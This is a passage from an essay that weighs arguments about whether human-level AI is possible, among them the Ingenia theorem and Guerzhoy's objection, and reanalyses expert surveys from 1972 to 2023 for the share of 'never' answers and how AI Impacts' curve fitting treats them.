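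The proof does show that a computer can do a large share of the work in solving a mathematical problem that had defeated people for 167 years. How large a share is disputed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore not a test of a computer working by itself. But nobody had a recipe for it that Claude could have followed, so it is hard to maintain that Claude only did the calculations.

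A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding and Claude supplied symbols that nobody yet understands. De Toffoli and Duede give this defender some support in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, though they do not appeal to Penrose. They argue that people should be able to grasp, share and learn from a proof, and that recent AI proofs have not met this standard. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the original proof would fill about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge suspected most of it was unnecessary. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the November 22 draft still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

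People's failure to understand the proof is not evidence that Claude doesn't understand it. If a human mathematician produced a correct proof that colleagues could not follow, they would not conclude that the mathematician understood nothing. Penrose expected a lack of understanding to limit what computers could do, but even if Claude understands none of the proof, that did not stop it from contributing to one of the hardest results in mathematics. A defender of Penrose could reply that computers could match any human performance and still understand nothing, but that position is like Searle's and is compatible with the premise that the risk arguments need.

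Success in mathematics may also reveal little about other abilities. Lean can check a system's proof at once, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for AI. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a peace treaty will hold or a company's strategy is wise, so the proof is much weaker evidence that computers will match people at tasks like these.

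### Learning to behave like a person

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant what Penrose denies. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is computation, and that some algorithm would therefore behave as people do. Their target is the claim that developers will inevitably find one soon by machine learning. They argue that this search is intractable, or impossibly slow.

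Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many accurate, unbiased examples of human behavior as she likes and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each example pairs a situation *s* with a behavior *b* that a person might show in it. Situations are represented as strings of *n* binary digits, or bits, and behaviors as strings of some other fixed length. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the subset that counts as human-like in situation *s*.

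Dr. Ingenia's task is to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that runs an algorithm *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| is the share of behaviors that are human-like, which is also the success rate of a program that picks behaviors at random. The margin *ε*(*n*) may be tiny, but it must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose behaviors are 10 bits long, so there are 1,024 of them, and 16 are human-like in each situation. Random choice then succeeds about 1.56% of the time. If situations are 100 bits long and the margin is 1/*n*², or 0.01 percentage points, a program that behaves like a person 1.58% of the time is good enough. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

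The task is harder than it looks because there are so many situations, and each additional bit doubles their number. The table assumes eight bits for each character of text.

| Length of situation | Characters of text | Possible situations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 1 | 256 |
| 24 bits | 3 | About 17 million |
| 96 bits | 12 | About 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| 320 bits | 40 | About 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> |

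A learner that had seen a billion different situations every second since the Big Bang would have seen only about half of one percent of the possible 12-character situations. There are more possible 40-character situations than atoms in the observable universe, and 40 characters is shorter than most sentences. Dr. Ingenia therefore needs a program that generalizes from the situations it has seen to the ones it hasn't, because she cannot collect an example of every situation.

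However, the difficulty of learning from examples depends on the pattern behind them, and a large number of possible situations does not by itself make learning hard. Suppose people always responded to a 100-bit situation by copying one particular bit, and the learner had to find out which. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> such situations, but each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong bits. After 14 examples, the chance that any of the 99 wrong bits still fits the data is below 1%.

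### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues use a technique called reduction to argue that Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable. They argue that anyone who could do it quickly could also quickly solve a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be hard. The solver is given examples that each pair a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and must determine whether some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly or no program within the size limit predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

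Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the examples, treating each string as a "situation" and each single bit as a "behavior".
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If this program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

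If a perfect program exists, Dr. Ingenia's method should find one that beats chance, and if none exists, no program can beat chance, so she would almost always be right about which case she faces. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting hundreds of classes into a timetable without a clash. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her fast learning method cannot exist, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

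The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for computers that can make random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. The lack of proof is a minor weakness, since much of computer science relies on similar assumptions. A more serious weakness is that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance need not have anything to do with people. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem as somewhat unnatural, with no special connection to human cognition.

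### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues' proof uses a single symbol for two different things. The symbol stands for the distribution of human situations and behaviors when they introduce the task, but for almost any distribution in the proof itself. A method might learn very well from human behavior and fail completely on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction fails at the first step. If the method has to work on every distribution, the reduction succeeds, but the task changes from imitating people to learning any pattern from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s is not feasible.

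Guerzhoy shows the error by applying the same proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. If we replace human behavior with ImageNet's labels, every step still holds, and we seem to have proved that no computer can feasibly learn to recognize the objects in these photographs. Computers have been doing so since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues cannot avoid this by saying that recognizing pictures is too narrow a task, because the mistake is in the reduction, which does not depend on how broad the task is.

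He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are NP-hard. Some of those puzzles are easy because they have special structure, and human behavior has plenty of structure too. For example, chess players keep to the rules, and writers mostly follow a grammar.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij answers that the proof covers only distributions that a fast process could generate, not every distribution. Human behavior would be among them if people are computers that think reasonably quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, because it still allows "behavior" generated by a cryptographic function. Such a function runs quickly but scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work out the rule from examples.

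Someone could defend the theorem by arguing that people can compute cryptographic functions too. Van Rooij and colleagues say that human cognition can, in principle, compute anything computable with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute every algorithm. When people do use pen and paper, the data could include their written steps, which might make the rule easy to learn. Without those steps, the task becomes artificial, like predicting someone's coded messages without the key. No human observer could do that either, so a machine that failed at it would not fall short of human intelligence.

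Guerzhoy says that anyone trying to prove that human behavior isn't learnable would first have to define "human-like" precisely. They would also have to account for the fact that every learning method favors some patterns over others, and may happen to favor the right ones. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable.

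Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI systems already seem quite human-like. They reply that more rigorous tests show such systems failing even the theorem's low standard. But that standard only requires doing slightly better than random choice. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France in a 40-character question, its reply is almost always acceptable, whereas a reply of random letters almost never would be. No such example can refute the theorem, which is about what happens as situations grow longer without limit. But the machines people build do far better than chance at lengths where the number of possible situations is already astronomical, so it is hard to believe that the theorem describes them.

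### Other ways to build a mind

Even if Guerzhoy were wrong, the Ingenia theorem would not affect the possibility premise, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable algorithm exists. They describe the task as "possible in principle but provably infeasible", and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle.

The theorem also applies only to building human-level AI by learning from samples of human behavior. Engineers who emulated a brain would measure its structure, which would give them information that its behavior alone might never reveal. Evolution produced human intelligence without examples of human behavior to copy. AI systems can also learn to do things that no person has done by practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check.

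Van Rooij and colleagues argue more generally that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must have a fast procedure that is certain to find it. They are right that nobody has such a procedure, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But engineers often succeed without a guarantee. The Wright brothers could not have proved in advance that their search for a working airplane would end in a reasonable time.

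### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They regard the brain as a complex system, whose parts and ways of interacting keep changing with its history and surroundings, and hold that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough. Since computers can only run mathematical models, they conclude that no computer will ever match human intelligence. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objects that this shows at most that current mathematics can't produce perfect models, not that such models are logically impossible, and that intelligence may not require a perfect model. The second objection seems decisive, since people are intelligent without being able to predict exactly what anyone will say tomorrow, and a machine wouldn't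 need to either. Landgrebe and Smith had also argued, in 2019, that for mathematical reasons no one could program a machine to master human conversation in full generality, but chatbots now converse fluently on almost any subject without containing a model of anyone's brain.

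## Polls from 1972 to 2016 that let experts answer "never"

Experts may doubt that human-level AI is possible even if nobody has proved it impossible. Between 1972 and 2017, pollsters repeatedly asked experts when machines would reach or surpass human-level intelligence, and usually accepted "never" as an answer. They did not ask whether such machines were possible in principle, so the "never" answers are the polls' closest measure of disbelief that human-level AI is possible.

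Anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible should answer "never", as should people who think it is possible but too difficult for humans to build and people who expect governments to ban it forever. The share of "never" answers is therefore normally an upper limit on the share of respondents who think human-level AI is impossible.

How useful this ceiling is depends on the kind of machine the question describes. Someone may expect machines to do most jobs by 2050 and still think they will never match people at everything, so a poll about machines that do most jobs would not count this person as a disbeliever. If the question describes a machine far beyond human level, the ceiling is valid but may be much too high, because many people who accept the premise will also answer "never".

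### The missing 38% of 1972

Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, ran the earliest of these polls. According to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), he first used the questionnaire in June 1972, at a small meeting he had organized on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence. He then distributed it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field.

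Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) presents the results as a graph and gives no response rate. One question was how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom reprint the answers as percentages: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62%, so a reader might suppose that the other 38% answered "never".

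That is almost certainly a mistake. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) takes the results from a clearer table that Firschein and colleagues published in 1973. In that table, 27% of respondents expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. These shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they account for every respondent. *Michie Survey*, a short account by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, also treats the table and the graph as the same data.

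The most likely explanation is that the numbers in Müller and Bostrom's list are counts of people, not percentages. If 62 people answered in those numbers, the shares would be 29%, 31% and 40%, close to those in the table, and only five of the 67 would have skipped the question. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) counts a similar number of respondents, 63.

The questionnaire does not seem to have offered "never" as an answer. Powell describes a scale from five to fifty years, and the published results add only "more than 50". Respondents who thought human-level machines were impossible could choose "more than 50" or leave the question blank, so anywhere from none to about two fifths of those who answered may have held that view.

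Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He did not report how many people answered. Respondents might have chosen "negligible" because they thought such machines were impossible, centuries away, or controllable, and the question did not distinguish between these reasons. Computer scientists were also not the only relevant experts. The director of the villa that hosted the Lake Como meeting thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

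Many computer scientists took the risk seriously without expecting human-level machines soon. The median estimate was fifty years, which Grace notes is longer than in almost all the surveys of the following four decades. She adds that the poll offered few options, so some people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up.

### One audience, three questions

In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project that had launched AI research. The audience included the surviving participants of the 1956 project, other prominent researchers, a few theoreticians, and graduate students whose attendance was funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. They answered multiple-choice questions using wireless voting devices. The organizers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three questions from the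 first day.

| Earliest date for | Answers | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 23 (19%) | 50 (41%) | 50 (41%) |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought | 89 | 44 (49%) | 26 (29%) | 19 (21%) |
| Understanding the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought | 110 | 51 (46%) | 44 (40%) | 15 (14%) |

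The first question closely follows the Dartmouth conjecture of 1955, but it replaces "in principle" with a forecast. It also sets an extreme standard, because one exception is enough to justify answering "never". A person who expected machines to surpass every scientist and general, but never to find a joke funny, could reasonably give that answer. Some people may also have thought that "every aspect of human intelligence" included consciousness, a suggestion that AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* credits to Muehlhauser.

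The other two questions are about what people will understand. They are easier to satisfy in that they mention only "human thought", but harder in that someone might expect machines to become intelligent by methods unrelated to the brain and still think that nobody will ever understand the brain. Even so, far fewer respondents answered "never" to these questions.

Some people must have given both answers, unless many of those who voted on architecture had skipped the first question. If none of them had, then of the 50 people who said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, at most 13 skipped the architecture question and at most 15 answered "never" to it. At least 22 of these 50 nevertheless thought that researchers would one day understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

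These 22 people may have believed that intelligence includes more than thought, in which case they did not contradict themselves. But their answers show why it would be wrong to cite the 41% as the share of experts who consider human-level AI impossible. Many of the voters were probably students, and nobody knows how many people were in the room. The risk arguments also do not depend on a machine simulating every aspect of human intelligence.

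### How sure is "never"?

At Dartmouth, a voter who was 55% sure that machines would never succeed had to press the same button as one who was completely sure. Müller and Bostrom avoided this problem in their 2012–2013 survey by asking about probabilities. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a nuclear war, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. For each probability, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

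| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Ticked "never" | What a "never" implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 of 170 (1.2%) | Over 90% sure that HLMI will never exist |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 of 170 (4.1%) | HLMI will more likely than not never exist |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 of 170 (16.5%) | More than a 10% chance that HLMI will never exist |

Someone who is 85% sure that HLMI will exist one day can name a year by which they think it is 10% likely to exist, and another for 50%. But they have to answer "never" for 90%, because they aren't that confident it will ever exist. They see only a 15% chance that HLMI will never exist, so it would be wrong to count them among the people who think it is impossible.

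Only seven people ticked "never" for 50%, so at least 21 of the 28 who ticked it for 90% thought the chance that HLMI would ever exist was at least 50% but less than 90%. Just two of the 170 respondents were more than 90% sure that it would never exist.

The respondents who did not tick "never" provide stronger evidence. If nobody skipped the question, 142 respondents, or 84%, named a year by which they would be 90% sure that HLMI existed. Anyone who is 90% sure that a machine will exist must, to be consistent, be at least 90% sure that it is possible. The respondents therefore broadly agreed, with fair confidence, that machines could do most human jobs. It is less clear how widely other experts shared this view, because so many of the replies came from the AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom do not break down the "never" answers by group, so their paper does not show how many of the 29 most-cited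 authors ticked that box.

### Thirty puzzling answers

When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8%, or about 30 people, chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Taken literally, this is a stronger denial than any of the "never" answers. If no method will ever contribute to HLMI, it is hard to see how anyone could build it.

Yet only seven people answered "never" for a 50% probability. If all 30 who said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI then answered the question about dates, at least 23 of them named a year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and at least 28 named a year for a 10% chance.

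Müller and Bostrom do not explain these answers. Some respondents may have meant that no single method would be enough, or that progress would come from something they did not regard as a method. Others may have ticked the wrong box, since the list had 17 options and allowed several choices. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so the 30 do not seem to have been a separate group who expected HLMI much later than everyone else.

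The 17.8% may not be the same people as the 16.5% who ticked "never" for 90%, and most of those who ticked "never" for 90% thought HLMI was at least as likely as not. The similar percentages therefore don't show that about one expert in six thought HLMI was impossible. The low figures are also somewhat doubtful, because if two dozen people could choose an answer that conflicts with their own forecasts, a count of two or seven is too small to be treated as exact.

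The respondents' confidence depended little on copying brains. From the same list of approaches, none of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, the route Chalmers mainly relied on, although 46% of the AGI group did.

### Answers left out of the averages

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians and means. They had little choice with the means, because "never" can't be averaged with years. But a median only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" can go last, after the year 5000.

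Leaving out the "never" answers hardly changes the 50% figure, because only seven people ticked that box. It matters more for the 90% figure. With all 170 answers in order, the median would lie about 60% of the way through the 142 named years instead of halfway, and would probably be later than 2075. Müller and Bostrom's summary, that experts think AI will "very likely" reach overall human ability by 2075, therefore leaves out the one respondent in six who would not give it a 90% chance by any date.

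Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, repeated the question with the same definition of HLMI. He suspected that the AGI researchers had skewed Müller and Bostrom's dates early. In January and February 2017, he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a news site for academic writing. Respondents could answer 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never".

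The experts expected HLMI much later than the readers did. The AI researchers' median year was 2061 for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2109 for a 90% chance, and the robotics experts' medians were 2065 and 2118. The readers' medians were 2039 and 2060. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors also gave earlier dates than Walsh's experts, with medians of 2050 and 2070, so the AGI group does not account for the whole difference between the two surveys.

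Walsh's survey covered more AI researchers than the other polls and did not recruit them at meetings about AGI, so it could have supplied the best figure for "never". But Walsh does not report how many people chose "never" or what share of those he contacted replied. The AI researchers' median year for a 90% chance was 2109. Since the last year on the list was 2100, more than half of them chose "after 2100" or "never". Nearly all of that group may have chosen "after 2100", or a large minority may have chosen "never".

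### People who refused to answer

People who think a question is confused may not answer it. Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference from which Müller and Bostrom drew one of their groups. He told them he would not think of responding to such a biased questionnaire, and that merely formulating it was "a waste of time". If many skeptics declined to respond for the same reason, the "never" figures are too low.

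Müller and Bostrom tried to include skeptics by asking people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Later they picked 28 people at random who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's averages, while the conference participant's dates were earlier than the conference group's mean but later than its median.

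Müller and Bostrom say they found no support for the worry about bias, though they admit that the sample is too small for a confident judgment. It can hardly address the worry, because the 25 people who refused a second time are the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's view. The philosophy group's response rate is a better reason to doubt that skeptics stayed away in large numbers. Müller and Bostrom describe this group as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily, yet 49% of its members replied, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors.

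### One in four on superintelligence

Oren Etzioni, then the head of the Allen Institute for AI, also suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. Eighty of them (41%) replied. According to Walsh, they included Geoffrey Hinton and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

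Etzioni's 2016 survey had one question, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in almost everything, including science, wisdom and social skills, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose "never".

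The 25% is the highest "never" figure from a poll of only eminent AI researchers, but the question was about superintelligence. A Fellow should have answered "never" if they expected machines to equal the best scientists but not become much smarter than them, or to surpass people in every science but never in wisdom. Anyone who thought human-level AI would never exist should also have answered "never", so at most a quarter of the respondents can have held that view.

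The Fellows had no way to say how sure they were, which makes it hard to compare them with Müller and Bostrom's respondents. If the Fellows chose the answer they thought most likely, they are best compared with the 4.1% who thought HLMI would more likely than not never exist, and they look six times as skeptical. Walsh notes that the two surveys look similar if we instead compare the Fellows' answers with those to the question about a 90% probability, but he warns against drawing many conclusions from such an ambiguous question.

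Etzioni presented the results as evidence that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the 67.5% who chose that answer on his side. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had himself answered "more than 25 years", objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked nothing about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. People also worry about climate change, although much of the harm lies more than 25 years ahead.

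Dafoe and Russell add that the same data would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI "inevitable". Their example shows how much the result depends on how the middle group is classified, but "inevitable" is too strong. A Fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely to arrive eventually would have chosen a date without calling it inevitable. The 75% figure does show that most of the Fellows who replied expected machines to surpass human intelligence at some point, so they can hardly have thought that human-level machines were impossible.

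In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not answer the point about the 75%, but he maintained that his article offered unique data and that scientists should use data to assess claims about AI risk.

His data are limited by the 113 Fellows who did not reply. The share of all Fellows who would have said "never" could be anywhere from 10%, if every non-respondent expected superintelligence eventually, to 69%, if none did. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the survey cannot rule either out.

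Dafoe and Russell also warn against saying "never" about a powerful technology. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is achievable, but not that experts who say "never" are usually wrong, since people tend to forget the technologies that experts rejected and nobody built.

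### How much dissent, and whether it changed

Across these polls, between about 4% and 41% of respondents expected that the machine in question would never exist. The 41% comes from an audience with many students, who were asked about machines that could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The 4% comes from a survey with a large share of AGI enthusiasts, in which the machine only had to be able to carry out most human professions. The Fellows' 25% is for superintelligence rather than human-level intelligence.

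These polls can reasonably be read as showing that between a few percent and a quarter of the experts who replied doubted that human-level AI was possible. The lower half of that range seems more likely, because "never" also covers people who thought it was possible but would never be built. In every poll known to have offered "never" and published the result, most respondents chose a date, so AI experts did not generally regard human-level machines as a fantasy. But a minority of this size would also make it wrong to say that practically all experts agreed they were possible.

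The polls are not reliable evidence of a trend in disbelief, because each figure comes from a different question and a different group of people. The share answering "never" was 41% in 2006, 4% in 2012 and 2013, and 25% in 2016. At Dartmouth, the share ranged from 14% to 41% across questions put to largely the same audience on a single day. That 27-point gap is larger than the 21-point rise between 2012 and 2016, and almost three quarters of the 37-point fall before it. Changes in wording alone could therefore account for most of the movement.

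The 1972 poll seems to have had no "never" option, so it cannot serve as the start of a trend. Walsh's survey used the same definition and the same three probabilities as Müller and Bostrom's, so it could have provided a second measurement, but he did not publish the number needed for the comparison. To find out whether disbelief has grown or shrunk, researchers would have to ask similar groups the same question several times, as they began to do with much larger samples in 2016.

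## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

Writers on AI risk most often take their expert forecasts from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace. She and her colleagues asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their best-known result is that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The method used to calculate that date assumes that such machines will eventually arrive, so the date doesn't prove that experts consider them possible. The researchers' original answers are better evidence on that question.

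*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal, and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question, which made this the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. The paper appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025.

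The earlier surveys covered only two of these conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, 738 people replied, or 17% of those contacted. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives a 2016 response rate of 21% and reports that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016. Changes in the results are therefore mostly differences between groups of people, and do not show individuals changing their minds. The wider reach of the 2023 survey probably had little effect on the results, since respondents from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest.

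### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about human-level performance in one of two ways. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's definition, which a machine could meet by doing most jobs as well as a typical person. Others forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

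| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Answers | 50% chance of FAOL | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 259 | 2136 | 97 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 461 | 2164 | 202 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 1,714 | 2116 | 774 |

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet the forecast date for FAOL was later than the date for HLMI by 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023.

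Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about occupations that are hard to automate may have made them more cautious. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. They also suggest that people may, despite the instructions, forecast when employers will adopt the machines.

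If the hard cases made people more careful, 2116 may be the more considered forecast, but if people were really forecasting adoption, 2047 is closer to what AI Impacts wanted to know. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, so a writer who cites only one date is choosing between them without evidence.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents in each group estimated the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within given numbers of years. In 2023, the people who estimated years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those who estimated chances put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines these two sets of answers, which separately give 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts.

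Some forecasts already look too late. In 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. The proof doesn't meet the survey's condition because Alpöge guided the work, but it still makes 27 years look long.

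### A curve that always approaches 100%

To get a single date, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three answers. The fitted curve shows the probability of HLMI by each future year. They then average everyone's curves and take the year in which the average reaches 50%.

Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, and so does their average. The method therefore cannot represent the possibility that HLMI will never exist. It would produce a 50% date even if every respondent thought HLMI was probably impossible.

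Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI is impossible. If it is possible, she expects it after 25 years on average, with the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not arrived already. Her probability that HLMI will exist within *t* years is

0.5 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/25</sup>).

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The table compares one respondent's beliefs with the gamma curve that best fits her three answers. The curve was calculated for this report by least squares, which Grace and colleagues also use.

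| Years from the survey | Her probability of HLMI | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 20 | 28% | 27% |
| 40 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 49% | 65% |
| 200 | Just under 50% | 84% |

The curve matches all three answers to within about a percentage point. However, it passes 50% after about 60 years, while her own probability never passes 50%. The FAOL question asked about 50 years instead of 40, and with the same beliefs about FAOL, she would have answered 43%, still below 50%.

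No other curve could fully solve this problem, because someone who is certain that HLMI will arrive, but thinks it may take centuries, could give almost the same three percentages as she did. To tell the two apart, AI Impacts would have to ask for the probability that HLMI will never exist, as Dreksler and colleagues did for AI with subjective experience.

If the same researcher had been asked for the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, she would have put 10% about six years away and answered "never" for the other two. Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years in the 2023 data. The best-fitting gamma curve would then give about a 14% chance after a century, far below her actual 49%. Her opinion would enter the average as 65% or 14%, depending on which version of the question she got.

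*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, found a related problem in the real data. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. In more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor, and the worst fits matched two answers but missed the one for 10% or 90%. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The respondent's remaining 10% might have included the possibility that the event would never happen, and the fit reduced that 10% to 0.02%.

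Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. This hardly changed the averages, so the gamma curves' poor fit does not explain the date of 2047. But his curves also forecast when something will happen without separating out the chance that it never will.

### How many people answered "never"

Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* typed numbers of years or percentages into blank boxes. They could enter 0%, but the questionnaire had no "never" option, and some people typed "never" or "infinity" where a number of years was expected. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number of years anyone else had given. In 2023, they used 100 million. They say the exact value made no difference to their analysis, but they do not report how many people gave such answers.

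Adamczewski's averages show how many respondents answered "never" in 2023. The average number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, although half of the respondents said 50 or less. Multiplied by the 875 people who got this version of the question, that average gives a total of about 400 million years, which corresponds to four "never" answers counted as 100 million years each. The average was 1,310 years for a 50% chance and 41 years for a 10% chance. A single "never" would have raised either average above 114,000, so nobody can have given that answer for 50% or 10%.

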